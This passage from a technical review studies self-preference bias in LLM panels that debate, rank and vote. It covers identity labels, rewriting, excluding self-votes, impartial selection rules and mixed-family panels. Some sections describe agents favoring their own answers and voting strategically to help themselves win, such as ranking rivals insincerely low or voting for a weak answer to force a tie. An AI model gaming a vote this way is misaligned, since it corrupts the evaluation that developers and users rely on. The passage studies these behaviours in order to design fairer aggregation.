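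*Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a tutoring system that both anonymizes and shuffles proposals. Four agents each propose what to say next to a student. One breaks the task into steps, one corrects misconceptions, one offers encouragement, and one prompts reflection. The agents comment on one another's anonymous proposals, revise their own, and then vote. Each ballot lists the proposals in random order, labeled A to D. In the voting prompt, each agent is described as an "impartial educational assessor" and instructed not to guess who wrote the proposals.

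Qiu and Gill intended the blinding to reduce self-favoring, but their experiment cannot show whether it did, because every vote was blind. Their 1,200 simulated sessions cover a single tutor and four voting rules, with no unblinded votes for comparison. An agent's role may also reveal which proposals it wrote. For example, a proposal to ask the student "What made you think of these two words?" almost certainly comes from the agent that prompts reflection.

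The results put a loose upper limit on self-voting. Under plurality, if all four agents vote for their own proposals, the vote is a four-way tie. The agents then criticize the proposals and vote again, and if the tie persists, a fixed order of roles decides. Plurality needed this fallback in 10% of 222 tutoring turns, so all four agents kept voting for themselves through both rounds in at most 10% of turns. One or two agents could still have voted for themselves much more often. A set of ballots that named each answer's author would have allowed a comparison with the anonymous ballots.

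### What labels did in a debate

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares prompts with and without labels showing who wrote each answer. The agents revised their own answers after reading another agent's, rather than voting on a list of candidates. The system then took a majority vote over the final answers.

Each debate had five agents built on the same model, and in the main experiments each agent saw one peer's answer. The researchers tested five models on GPQA science questions, MMLU professional medicine questions, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag). The standard prompt introduced the agent's earlier answer with "This was your most recent opinion" and gave the peer's answer as another agent's opinion. The anonymized prompt listed both as agents' opinions, in random order.

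The measurements use only cases in which the agent and its peer had disagreed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's previous answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 100%, because an agent sometimes gives a third answer. The gap between them is

Δ = conformity − obstinacy.

A positive gap does not have to mean bias, since an agent may switch because it already thought the peer's answer quite likely. Choi and colleagues use a model of belief to separate this from the effect of identity. The agent starts with a positive number, α, for each possible answer, which represents its confidence in that answer. After reading the two opinions, it adds a weight *w*(self) to its own previous answer and *w*(peer) to its peer's. The probability that it now gives a particular answer is that answer's number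 divided by *T*, the total of all the numbers. Therefore

conformity = [α(peer) + *w*(peer)] / *T*

obstinacy = [α(self) + *w*(self)] / *T*

Δ = [α(peer) − α(self)] / *T* + [*w*(peer) − *w*(self)] / *T*.

The first term of Δ comes from what the agent already believed. The second comes from treating the two authors differently.

Suppose an agent starts with 3 for its own answer, 2 for its peer's and 1 for everything else. With labels, it adds 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, which gives 4, 5 and 1 out of a total of 10, so it is more likely to switch than to stay, and Δ is 0.1. Without labels, it adds 2 to its own answer and 2 to its peer's, which gives 5, 4 and 1, so it is more likely to stay, and Δ is −0.1.

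The Identity Bias Coefficient is the labeled gap minus the anonymized gap, here 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. If anonymization makes the two weights equal and changes nothing else, the coefficient equals [*w*(peer) − *w*(self)] / *T*. A positive value means the labels shifted the agent toward the peer's answer, and a negative value means they shifted it toward its own.

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In the same 18, obstinacy rose when the researchers removed the labels. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B:

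| Model and benchmark | Conformity, labeled | Conformity, anonymized | Obstinacy, labeled | Obstinacy, anonymized | Identity Bias Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 0.800 | 0.512 | 0.192 | 0.488 | 0.584 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.549 | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 0.618 | 0.509 | 0.382 | 0.473 | 0.200 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.486 | 0.475 | −0.015 |
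| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.233 | 0.302 | 0.535 | 0.459 | −0.145 |

The labels therefore mostly made agents defer to other agents, and removing them led agents to keep their own answers more often. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B switched answers more often than it kept its own when it saw labels, but without them it usually kept its own.

In this experiment, the increase in obstinacy was usually an improvement. The two answers came from the same model and were equally good on average, so an agent that ignored authorship should have kept its own answer about as often as it switched. Most of the anonymized results are close to that balance. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymization reduced the rate at which agents abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct one by only 14.9%.

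Overall accuracy nevertheless hardly changed. Choi and colleagues argue that their model predicts this, because removing labels gives the agents no new evidence about the correct answer. The small number of disagreements probably contributed too. The four rates for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU are consistent with a total of 125 disagreements, while five agents answering 272 questions gave 1,360 answers, so even a large change among the disagreements would have little effect on overall accuracy.

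The name "Identity Bias Coefficient" implies that identity accounts for the whole difference, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. The labeled prompt always put the peer's answer last, just before the instruction to "consider these agents' opinions". An agent that gives extra weight to whatever it read last would appear to defer to its peer, and so would one that took "these agents" to mean only the others. A prompt that kept the labels but shuffled the answers would help separate these effects.

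The coefficient also depended on the set-up. It grew in a second round of debate. For Qwen2.5-7B, it shrank when four peers disagreed with the agent instead of one, which is closer to voting on a panel. Giving the agents different personas, such as doctor and programmer, reduced the coefficient from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions.

Names can also carry useful information, which anonymization removes. To check for this loss, the researchers measured how often Qwen2.5-7B agents adopted the answers of the doctor and of a general assistant. Anonymization cut both rates by a third, from 52.2% to 34.8% for the doctor and from 64.3% to 42.9% for the assistant. However, the doctor and the assistant each answered about 80% of the questions correctly on their own, so the test gives little evidence about a panel with one much stronger member, whose name would give the others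 a good reason to defer.

### What names did in a shared ranking

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested the effect of showing names on a task much closer to voting. For 200 of the physicians' questions, all eight judges ranked the same eight answers again, with each answer labeled with the model that had written it. The judges favored their own answers very slightly more when names were hidden. The average Answer Rank Bias was +1.24 places with names hidden and +1.15 with names shown, a statistically significant difference of 0.09 places (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15).

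| Judge | Bias with names hidden | Bias with names shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.98 | +2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.26 | +2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.23 | +1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.98 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.78 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.71 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.22 | +0.16 |

Seven of the eight figures were lower with names shown, but only the change for Claude Opus 5 remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing eight judges separately.

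Even where names had no effect on self-preference, they could still have changed the rankings and who won. If every judge moves an answer up because it carries a respected name, the author's ranking and the outside voters' rankings of it improve together, and Answer Rank Bias stays the same.

Labels made a large difference in the debates and almost none in the medical rankings. These findings are compatible because the labels gave the agents different information. Any agent can recognize its own answer from the label "Your most recent opinion", but only an agent that knows it is called "GPT-5.6 Sol" can recognize its answer from that name. The medical study's prompt cast each judge as "an expert US physician", and the paper does not mention telling the judges which models they were. Lehr and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o showed how much telling a model its identity can matter.

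The experiments could also detect different kinds of preference. Every agent in a debate ran on the same model, so a preference for that model's style would have favored both answers equally. In the medical comparison, the answers came from eight different models, so a judge's preference for its own model's text could raise its answer's ranking. The near balance in the anonymized debates therefore can't be used to predict how a panel of different models will vote when names are hidden.

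In both results, removing labels moved agents toward their own answers, but the evidence from actual voting suggests the opposite. Tian and colleagues' panel deadlocked more often when the system displayed the models' names than when it hid them, and every deadlock with names displayed involved a self-vote. Deadlocks can have other causes, but this comparison comes closest to a propose-then-vote system, so it is a good reason to hide the names, even though GPT-5 still voted mostly for itself when they were hidden.

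### Voting with earlier work in view

An agent that can look up its own answer in the conversation will not necessarily favor it. The evidence on whether an agent's earlier work makes it prefer its own answer is indirect.

Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested whether older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defend a choice they have already made. In one experiment, 17 models chose one option from each of five pairs, where every option had ten good or bad features. Later in the same conversation, the models had to say which option each feature belonged to. The feature lists were still in the conversation, so the models could have checked every answer. Most nevertheless tended to credit good features to the options they had chosen. Larger models usually did this less than smaller ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet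 showed no significant bias.

In a second experiment, which did not depend on recalling features, models had to interpret neutral facts about two people, one who had been chosen and one who had been rejected. GPT-4o then rated how favorable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5. When the prompt said that a person "was chosen", interpretations averaged 2.30 for the chosen person and −1.6 for the rejected one. When it said "was chosen by you", the averages were 3.50 and −2.3.

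The words "by you" widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.8 points, but telling the model only that someone had been chosen was enough to produce two-thirds of the larger gap. This could matter in systems such as RoundTable, where the group's current decision appears among the candidates. Zhuang and colleagues recommend removing personal wording such as "by you" from prompts.

Their agents chose between ready-made options rather than writing answers or voting on them, so the results may not carry over to a panel. The debate experiments are a reason for caution, because agents there mostly deferred when the prompt included the words "your most recent opinion". The difference may come from the tasks. A debate prompt presents another agent's argument and asks for an updated answer, while the second experiment asked models to describe the two sides of a decision already made. A ballot resembles both,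 since the agent has already committed to an answer and must now compare it with others.

A direct test would have the same agents vote twice on the same anonymous, shuffled lists, once in their old conversations and once in new ones. If self-votes were more common in the old conversations, the earlier work would be the cause. However, starting a new conversation may remove calculations or search results that would help the agent judge all the answers. The system could avoid this by giving the useful material to every voter without revealing which agent produced it.

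### Rewriting the answers

Even in a fresh context with no names, an answer's text can reveal its author or appeal to its author's taste. *Beyond the Surface* tested whether rewording the answers reduces the resulting bias. DeepSeek-V3, which was not one of the judges under test, reworded both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The researchers measured bias as the percentage of comparisons that a judge awarded to its own answers, minus the percentage that a group of outside judges awarded to those answers. They left DeepSeek-V3 out of that group for this experiment so that it would not judge its own rewording.

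| Judge | Common style | Bias before (percentage points) | Bias after (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

Rewriting removed 30% to 61% of the measured bias in these examples. The researchers suggest that the content of the answers may account for some of the remaining bias. The shared standards or mistakes described earlier would have this effect. The two answers in each pair came from a large and a small model of the same family, so the experiment does not show how well rewriting works when the answers come from different developers' models.

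Part of the reduction may come from improvements to weak answers rather than from less partial judging. Suppose a weak judge chooses at random, so it picks its own answers in half the comparisons, while outside judges pick them in only 30%. The measured bias is 20 points, even though the judge doesn't favor its own answers. If a stronger model then rewrites the answers and improves the weak ones, the outside judges might pick the weak judge's answers in 43% of comparisons. The measured bias would fall to 7 points with no change in the judge. This could matter for a judge like Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest measured bias at the start.

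Rewriting can also make it harder for a panel to vote for the best answer, because a rewriter that repairs poor explanations removes some of the differences the voters are supposed to notice. It can also introduce mistakes. To check that the meaning had survived, the researchers converted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers, before and after rewriting, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and plotted them. The two sets of points largely overlapped. This is reasonable evidence that the answers stayed on the same subjects, but such a plot would hardly show a changed dosage or a missing "not", either of which could make a correct answer wrong.

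Lighter changes, such as Mahbub and Feng's two-word substitutions, are less risky and can still reduce self-preference. Programs are safer to change because an automatic formatter can standardize their spacing and line breaks without affecting what they do, but variable names and comments would still reveal some of the author's style.

With prose, the developer also has to decide which version the user receives. If the panel votes on rewritten answers but the system delivers the winner's original text, the user may get a muddled explanation that won only because the rewriter cleaned it up. If the system delivers the rewritten text, the user gets any mistakes the rewriter added. One compromise is to vote on the rewritten answers and deliver the winner's original text after a separate model checks that the two versions agree on every fact and instruction. Rewriting and checking add two steps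 to the vote, and an agent that favors its own reasoning can still vote for its own answer.

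## Not counting votes for one's own answer

Under self-exclusion, an agent can still favor its own answer, but its vote for that answer isn't counted. The program that runs the vote knows which agent wrote each answer, so it can exclude these votes even when the agents can't tell who wrote which answer.

The program can leave an agent's own answer off the list it receives, or show the full list and ignore anything the agent submits about its own answer. The two versions give different results under plurality voting, because an agent that sees the full list and votes for itself loses its only vote. If its own answer had been hidden, it would have voted for the best of the others. Showing the full list, however, lets the developer keep measuring self-preference. It also avoids telling the agent that every answer on the list belongs to a rival, information that a strategic agent could exploit.

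### Leaving self-votes out of the count

If agents cast approval ballots, the program deletes each agent's approval of its own answer. If they give scores, the program averages only the scores each answer receives from the other agents, so with *n* agents each answer has *n* − 1 scores.

Rankings need one more step. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, rank the answers on their panel. Agent B ranks them A, C, B, and agent C ranks them B, A, C. Agent A judges B's answer the best and ranks them B, A, C. If the program deletes the self-ranks and averages the remaining ranks, B wins with an average rank of 1.0, ahead of A with 1.5.

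Now suppose agent A moves its own answer to first place, so its ballot reads A, B, C. The program still deletes the self-rank, but B remains in second place on that ballot. B's average worsens to 1.5 and ties with A's. Agent A has gained from its bias even though the program did not count its self-vote.

To prevent this, the program has to renumber the remaining answers. With *r*(*k*, *j*) again as agent *k*'s place for answer *j*, the new place is

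*r*′(*k*, *j*) = *r*(*k*, *j*) − 1 if agent *k* ranked its own answer above *j*, and *r*(*k*, *j*) otherwise.

This step puts B first and C second on agent A's ballot, wherever A ranks itself, and B wins again. The recalculated medical ranking did not include this step, so GPT-5.6 Sol still lowered its rivals' standing when it moved its own answers up.

Kemeny–Young doesn't need renumbering, because it uses only the order of each pair of answers. The program ignores every pair that includes the voter's own answer. When two answers are compared, neither author's ballot counts, which leaves three ballots per pair in a panel of five and one in a panel of three.

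The five-agent score table in the first section shows how much this can change. Treat its ballots as unbiased again, and let each agent's single vote go to its favorite among the other answers:

| Rule | All votes counted | Self-votes excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | A wins with 2 votes | B and C tie with 2 votes each |
| Approval | B wins with 4 approvals | B wins with 3 approvals |
| Borda, renumbered | C wins with 14 points | C wins with 10 points |
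| Mean score | A wins with 6.4 | A, B and C tie at 5.5 |
| Kemeny–Young | B wins | C wins |

Under mean score, A's lead had depended on the 10 from its own author. Under Kemeny–Young, B beat C by three to two when all ballots were counted, and one of B's three supporters was agent 3, which wrote C but ranked B higher. Self-exclusion discards that vote along with agent 2's vote for its own answer, B, and C then wins by two to one. An agent that ranks another answer above its own is probably not showing self-preference bias, so its vote may be worth keeping. But a rule that counted agents' votes on their own answers only when those votes were unfavorable would penalize the agents that judge their own answers honestly.

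### What small panels lose

Two agents that can't vote for their own answers must vote for each other's, so they always tie and the tie-break decides the winner. Having them score each other's answers instead usually avoids a tie, but scoring may favor the harsher marker. If agent A gives B's answer a 6 and B gives A's answer an 8, A wins, perhaps only because it is the stricter judge.

Excluding self-scores still favors strict agents in larger panels. Suppose one of three agents gives every answer 5 and the other two give every answer 7. With self-scores, all three answers average 6.33. Without them, the strict agent's answer averages 7 and the other two average 6. Turning each agent's scores into a ranking removes this advantage.

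Under self-exclusion, an answer in a three-agent plurality vote needs the votes of both other agents to win outright. This can discard useful information from a strong agent. Suppose only agent A has the correct answer and would vote for it, while agents B and C each have an independent 60% chance of voting for it. If A may vote for its own answer, one more vote is enough, so the correct answer wins at least 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. Under self-exclusion, it wins outright only if both B and C vote for it, which happens 0.6² = 36% of the time. In another 48% of cases, only one of them does. Agent A must then vote for a wrong answer, which either gives that answer two votes or produces a three-way tie.

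This loss shrinks as the panel grows, and it disappears if the other agents can recognize the best answer. Claude Opus 5 stayed first in the medical comparison without its own votes, so the other agents could do so there. The loss is greatest on questions that only one agent can solve, because the others may not recognize a correct solution.

Self-exclusion also works badly with merging. If three of five agents answer 42, none of the three may vote for the merged option, so it can receive at most two votes, while a wrong answer with a single author can receive four. The rule therefore penalizes agreement between agents, which is usually a sign that an answer is correct. A system that merges answers would do better to count each author as a supporter, as majority voting does.

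### How an agent can still help itself win

Self-exclusion removes the direct effect of a self-vote, but an agent's other votes can still help its own answer. Suppose agent B votes for A and agent C votes for B. If agent A votes for B, B wins by two votes to one. If A instead votes for C, which it may consider the worst answer, all three answers have one vote. A random tie-break then gives A a one-in-three chance of winning, and a fixed order that lists A first guarantees that A wins.

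Not counting an agent's vote for its own answer does not make a voting rule impartial, because the rest of its ballot can still affect whether that answer wins. If agents submit rankings or scores, an agent can still place its strongest rival insincerely low.

This may not matter much if agents vote sincerely. Agent A in the example has to know or guess how the others voted, and also be trying to win. Developers have more reason to worry if the agents see a running tally, or if their instructions reward winning, as in the Hunger Game debates.

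### What an impartial rule cannot guarantee

Economists and computer scientists have studied impartial rules for groups of people who choose one of their own members for a prize or a post. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) let each agent vote for any number of other agents, or for none, and assume that an agent cares only about whether it is selected. They ask how many votes an impartial rule can guarantee its winner, relative to the agent with the most votes.

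An impartial rule that is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same winner from the same ballots, cannot guarantee that the winner has any votes. Suppose that two agents vote for each other and nobody else receives a vote. The rule selects only one agent, so at least one of these two, say agent 2, loses. If agent 2 withdraws its vote, an impartial rule must still make it lose. But agent 2 is then the only agent with a vote, so the winner has none.

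Alon and colleagues prove that selecting more agents doesn't help if the rule selects a fixed number *k* of the *n* agents and leaves at least one out. Even a rule that eliminates only one agent must sometimes eliminate the only agent that received votes. They compare this to the television show *Survivor*, and the result applies equally to contests such as Peer Arena, where models vote one another out.

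Their proof depends on whether a total is odd or even. When nobody votes, the rule leaves out some agent, Z. The proof considers only the cases where each of the other *n* − 1 agents either votes for Z or abstains. There are 2^(*n* − 1) such cases, an even number, and the rule selects *k* agents in each, so the total number of selections is even.

If the rule always selects an agent who is the only one with votes, it selects Z in every case except the one without votes, so it selects Z an odd number of times. No other agent's vote can affect whether that agent is selected. The cases where the rule selects that agent therefore come in pairs that differ only in that agent's vote, so their number is even. The total number of selections is then odd, which contradicts the even total above.

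The proof depends on agents being able to abstain. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) instead studies agents that each nominate exactly one other agent, as in a plurality vote with self-exclusion. Its result, as reported in *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013), is hardly better. A deterministic impartial rule must sometimes select an agent that nobody nominated, or select an agent with one nomination when another has *n* − 1. In a panel of five, the second case means an answer with one vote beats an answer with four.

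### Rules that use chance

Impartial rules can do better if they make some choices at random. Alon and colleagues proposed a partition mechanism, which works as follows when it selects one agent:

1. Toss a fair coin for each agent to make it either a voter or a candidate.
2. Count only the votes that voters cast for candidates.
3. Select the candidate with the most votes, and break ties at random. If there are no candidates, select any agent at random.

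This rule is impartial because voters cannot win and candidates' ballots do not count. On average, its winner has at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular agent, because that agent has a 50% chance of being a candidate and, if it is one, half its supporters on average are voters.

Fischer and Klimm showed that the guarantee improves when the most popular agent has more votes. If it has an even number *v* of votes, the guaranteed share is

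1/2 − C(*v*, *v*/2) / 2^(*v* + 2),

where C(*v*, *v*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *v* supporters. This gives 37.5% for two votes and 40.6% for four. The share approaches one half as the number of votes grows but never reaches it.

A system for language models could toss the coins before the agents write anything, so that only the candidates write answers and the voters are outside judges. This would avoid generating answers that cannot win, but a strong agent that became a voter would not contribute an answer.

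Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism uses more of the votes:

1. Put the agents in a random order. The first agent becomes the leader, with a recorded count of zero.
2. Take the next agent and count the votes it received from agents earlier in the order, leaving out the current leader's vote.
3. If this count is at least as high as the leader's recorded count, the new agent becomes the leader. Its recorded count now includes the old leader's vote, if it received it.
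4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last agent. The final leader wins.

*A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) explains that this rule is impartial because it considers an agent's votes only after eliminating that agent. On average, the winner has at least half as many votes as the most popular agent.

If agents may abstain, no impartial rule can guarantee the agent with the most votes more than a 50% chance of winning. When two agents vote for each other, a rule that treats them alike gives each at most a 50% chance. If one withdraws its vote, it becomes the only agent to have received a vote, but its chance stays the same because under an impartial rule an agent's vote cannot affect its own chance of winning.

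The guarantees are better if every agent votes for exactly one other. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves that the permutation mechanism then guarantees two-thirds, up from the seven-twelfths that Fischer and Klimm had proved. Fischer and Klimm also calculated that, under this condition, no impartial rule can guarantee more than five-sixths with three agents, or more than three-quarters with four or five.

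The table shows how the rules differ in the example where agent B votes for A and agent C votes for B. It gives each answer's chance of winning, with ties broken at random. The figures for the permutation mechanism come from working through all six possible orders.

| Rule | If A votes for B: A, B, C | If A votes for C: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality with self-exclusion | 0%, 100%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
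| Partition mechanism | 33%, 46%, 21% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Permutation mechanism | 33%, 67%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Under both impartial rules, agent A has the same chance of winning however it votes, so it gains nothing by voting for C. But when A votes sincerely for B, B has two of the three votes and can still lose. The partition mechanism selects C, which has no votes, about a fifth of the time.

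Unanimous support from the other agents does not guarantee that an answer wins either. If all four other agents in a panel of five vote for the same answer, the permutation mechanism selects that answer 80% of the time. The answer loses whenever its author comes first in the random order, because the next agent then takes the lead automatically. The partition mechanism selects it only 48% of the time. A developer who uses either rule therefore rejects many answers with clear majorities to remove an incentive that the agents may not have.

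The guarantees concern how many votes the chosen answer receives, not whether it is correct, and they cover only one agent acting alone. Alon and colleagues show that, with *n* agents, a rule that withstands strategic voting by groups can guarantee at most 1/(*n* − 1) of the top agent's votes, hardly more than picking an agent at random. This limit matters if copies of one model, or models from the same family, support one another's answers.

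An impartial rule doesn't give agents a reason to judge carefully either. Fischer and Klimm contrast it with a scheme the US National Science Foundation tried in one program, where applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Applicants improved their chances if their reviews agreed with the other reviews of the same proposals. This rewarded careful reviewing, but the scheme was deliberately not impartial, because applicants' reviews of others affected their own success.

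### Rankings with and without self-votes

Two studies ranked language models with and without their self-votes, using ordinary self-exclusion. In the 2024 *Language Model Council* experiment, 20 models replied to 100 accounts of conflicts between people. Every model then judged each reply against one by Qwen-1.5-32B, with the two replies shown in both orders. The study found the rankings with and without self-votes "broadly identical".

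Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the whole council did. Llama-3-8B overrated itself the most relative to the council, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude 3 Opus rated itself 0.08 lower than the council did. The average difference was only 0.03.

With so many judges, self-votes were unlikely to change the ranking. If the council's score were a simple average, Llama-3-8B's votes for itself would have raised its score by about 0.011. That is enough to pass a model with a close score, such as Mistral-medium, which finished 0.007 behind it, but not to move far up the list. In a panel of three, the same self-preference would raise its average by about 0.07. The models' replies were also compared with a fixed reply rather than with one another, so a model that overrated its own reply did not lower the other models' scores on the same ballot.

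The researchers assumed that the models did not remember what they had written, and they suggest that leaving out self-grades may become the default once models do. An agent that votes in the same conversation where it wrote its answer already remembers it.

Gao and colleagues published a Kemeny–Young comparison in 2025 and revised it in 2026. The six models directly ranked one another's answers and their own from anonymous, shuffled lists. For the version without self-votes, the researchers treated the rank each model gave its own answer as missing. The table shows each model's average place with and without these self-ranks, where 1 is best. GPT-4 wrote the questions in the first three sets.

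| Questions | GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o (Aug. 2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 2.40 → 2.71 | 2.33 → 2.35 | 3.48 → 3.60 | 4.60 → 4.52 | 3.98 → 4.02 | 4.21 → 4.13 |
| Advanced mathematics | 2.25 → 2.51 | 2.37 → 2.33 | 3.47 → 3.55 | 3.86 → 3.78 | 3.69 → 3.69 | 5.37 → 5.29 |
| Chinese language | 2.40 → 2.66 | 1.82 → 1.90 | 4.14 → 4.28 | 4.44 → 4.50 | 3.50 → 3.58 | 4.70 → 4.60 |
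| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.74 → 1.92 | 2.52 → 2.70 | 3.08 → 3.06 | 3.48 → 3.32 | 4.68 → 4.72 | 5.50 → 5.46 |
| Science (GPQA) | 1.48 → 1.52 | 3.44 → 3.52 | 2.76 → 2.82 | 4.90 → 4.78 | 4.02 → 4.08 | 4.40 → 4.24 |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 1.39 → 1.65 | 3.33 → 3.38 | 2.27 → 2.54 | 5.00 → 4.70 | 4.21 → 4.21 | 4.81 → 4.90 |
| Chinese exams (CEval) | 3.26 → 3.50 | 2.76 → 2.62 | 2.98 → 3.22 | 2.84 → 2.68 | 5.28 → 5.12 | 3.88 → 3.74 |
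| Following instructions (IFEval) | 1.76 → 2.18 | 2.88 → 3.04 | 3.38 → 3.50 | 3.56 → 3.46 | 5.36 → 5.30 | 4.06 → 4.00 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 1.58 → 1.78 | 3.12 → 3.38 | 3.36 → 3.26 | 3.80 → 3.76 | 4.96 → 4.82 | 4.18 → 4.30 |
| Creative writing | 1.96 → 2.22 | 3.04 → 3.04 | 3.22 → 3.30 | 3.60 → 3.48 | 4.90 → 4.88 | 4.28 → 4.28 |

The order of the models stayed the same on six of the ten sets. On each of the other four, two adjacent models swapped places: first and second on advanced mathematics, second and third on programming, third and fourth on following instructions, and fifth and sixth on MMLU.

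The averages without self-ranks may not all come from the same count. When a rule puts six models in places 1 to 6, the places add up to 21. The averages with self-ranks also add up to 21, apart from rounding, but those without self-ranks add up to between 20.88 and 21.52. One explanation is that the researchers counted the votes separately for each model, leaving out that model's own, as a table caption in the paper describes. The averages would then show how much each model gained from its own votes, but they would not form the single ranking that a panel with self-exclusion would produce.

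Gao and colleagues also compared the combined rankings with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes. Overall, the rankings that included self-votes matched the leaderboard best, and those that excluded them matched it almost as well. The researchers conclude that Kemeny–Young largely corrects for self-preference even when self-votes are counted.

This result is weaker support for keeping self-votes than it appears. The leaderboard ranks models overall, and nobody on the site judged the answers in this experiment. If a weak model wrote the best answer to a question, a combined ranking that put that answer first would match the leaderboard less closely. Self-preference by a model near the top of the leaderboard would improve the match. The researchers also report no significance test for the small difference between the two versions.

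Averages over many questions can hide changes in which model wins each one. Suppose self-votes give model A the win on ten questions that B would otherwise have won, and give B the win on ten that A would have won. If the two models simply swap first and second place each time, their average ranks stay the same even though 20 questions have a different winner. On the 50 GPQA questions, removing self-ranks worsened the leading GPT-4o model's average rank by 0.04, a net loss of two places. The model could have dropped one place on two questions, or risen on some and fallen on others across many more.

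## Panels drawn from different model families

Self-exclusion discards an agent's vote for the answer it wrote, but not its vote for an answer by another copy of the same model. The agent may favor that answer for the same reasons it favors its own, so a developer who builds a panel from several copies has to decide whether "self" includes the other copies.

The narrowest definition of "self" in self-preference is a single run, meaning one agent in one conversation. A wider definition is the model, which covers all copies with the same weights (the numbers set by training). These copies differ only in their instructions and in the randomness in how their text is generated. The widest definition is the model family, which also includes related models.

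The right choice of panel depends on what causes the bias. A label such as "your answer", or earlier work in the conversation, can bias an agent only toward the answer from its own run. Bias from familiarity extends to answers from every copy of the model, because copies with the same weights and prompt assign the same probability to a given text, whichever copy wrote it. Copies also tend to share standards and mistakes, and other models in the same family may share some of them.

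### Three copies on a panel of five

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are copies of one model and write answers A, B and C. Agents 4 and 5 run on two other models and write D and E. D is the best answer, followed by A and then B. Each agent has one vote and can't vote for its own answer.

| Voters and rule | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias, own answer excluded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
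| Copies favor their model's answers, own answer excluded | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies favor their model's answers, all answers by the voter's model excluded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without bias, D wins by four votes to one. If the copies always prefer their own model's text, agents 2 and 3 vote for A and agent 1 votes for B. Agent 4 can't vote for D, so it votes for A, the best of the other answers. A then wins with three votes, although no agent has voted for its own answer.

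Excluding every answer by the voter's model breaks up the bloc, but it creates a new problem. Only agents 4 and 5 may now vote for A, while four agents may vote for D. If A were the best answer and D the second best, A would get both of its possible votes and still lose to D by three to two. The program can correct this by comparing shares:

share(*j*) = (votes for *j*) / (number of agents allowed to vote for *j*).

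A then has two out of two votes and D has three out of four, so A wins. But A's share depends on only two voters, so one poor judgment would halve it. Giving each model a single place on the panel avoids this problem.

### Three kinds of panel

When every agent on a panel is a copy of the same model, as in Kaesberg and colleagues' study, a preference for that model's text favors all candidate answers equally. On a panel of three copies and two agents from other models, the same preference favors only the copies' answers. The mixed panel is therefore more exposed to this bias than a panel of five copies, even though it is more diverse.

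| Panel | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of one model | Any advantage from a preference for that model's text | Preference for the voter's own run, and mistakes that all copies make |
| Different families, with every member competing | Blocs of copies or siblings, if each family has one member | Self-votes unless the rule excludes them, any incentive to win, and mistakes common to several families |
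| Outside voters with no answer in the contest | Self-votes and the incentive to win | Preference for the voter's own family if that family has a candidate, and mistakes common to several families |

Voters that contribute no answers remove the most self-preference, but the developer has to run extra models, and a strong model used as a voter can't also submit an answer. Choosing voters from families without a candidate would avoid family preference too, but few developers have enough good models to form separate groups for answering and voting.

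Leaving out only the judge that shares a family with the candidate takes fewer resources. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of a questioning game between models, tested this with a panel of three judges. Each judge rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. Leaving out the same-family judge changed the study's main comparison by at most 0.08 points and did not change the models' ranking.

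### How much judges favor their own family

The family figure in the medical comparison included the model that wrote each answer, so it could not isolate a preference for other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* avoids this problem because no judge in its main experiment evaluated its own text. It covers four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared all six pairs of candidate families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

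A judge's support for an answer is 1 if it picks that answer in both orders, 0.5 if the order changes its choice, and 0 if it picks the other answer both times. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge family *j* gives to candidate family *c*. The family lift is

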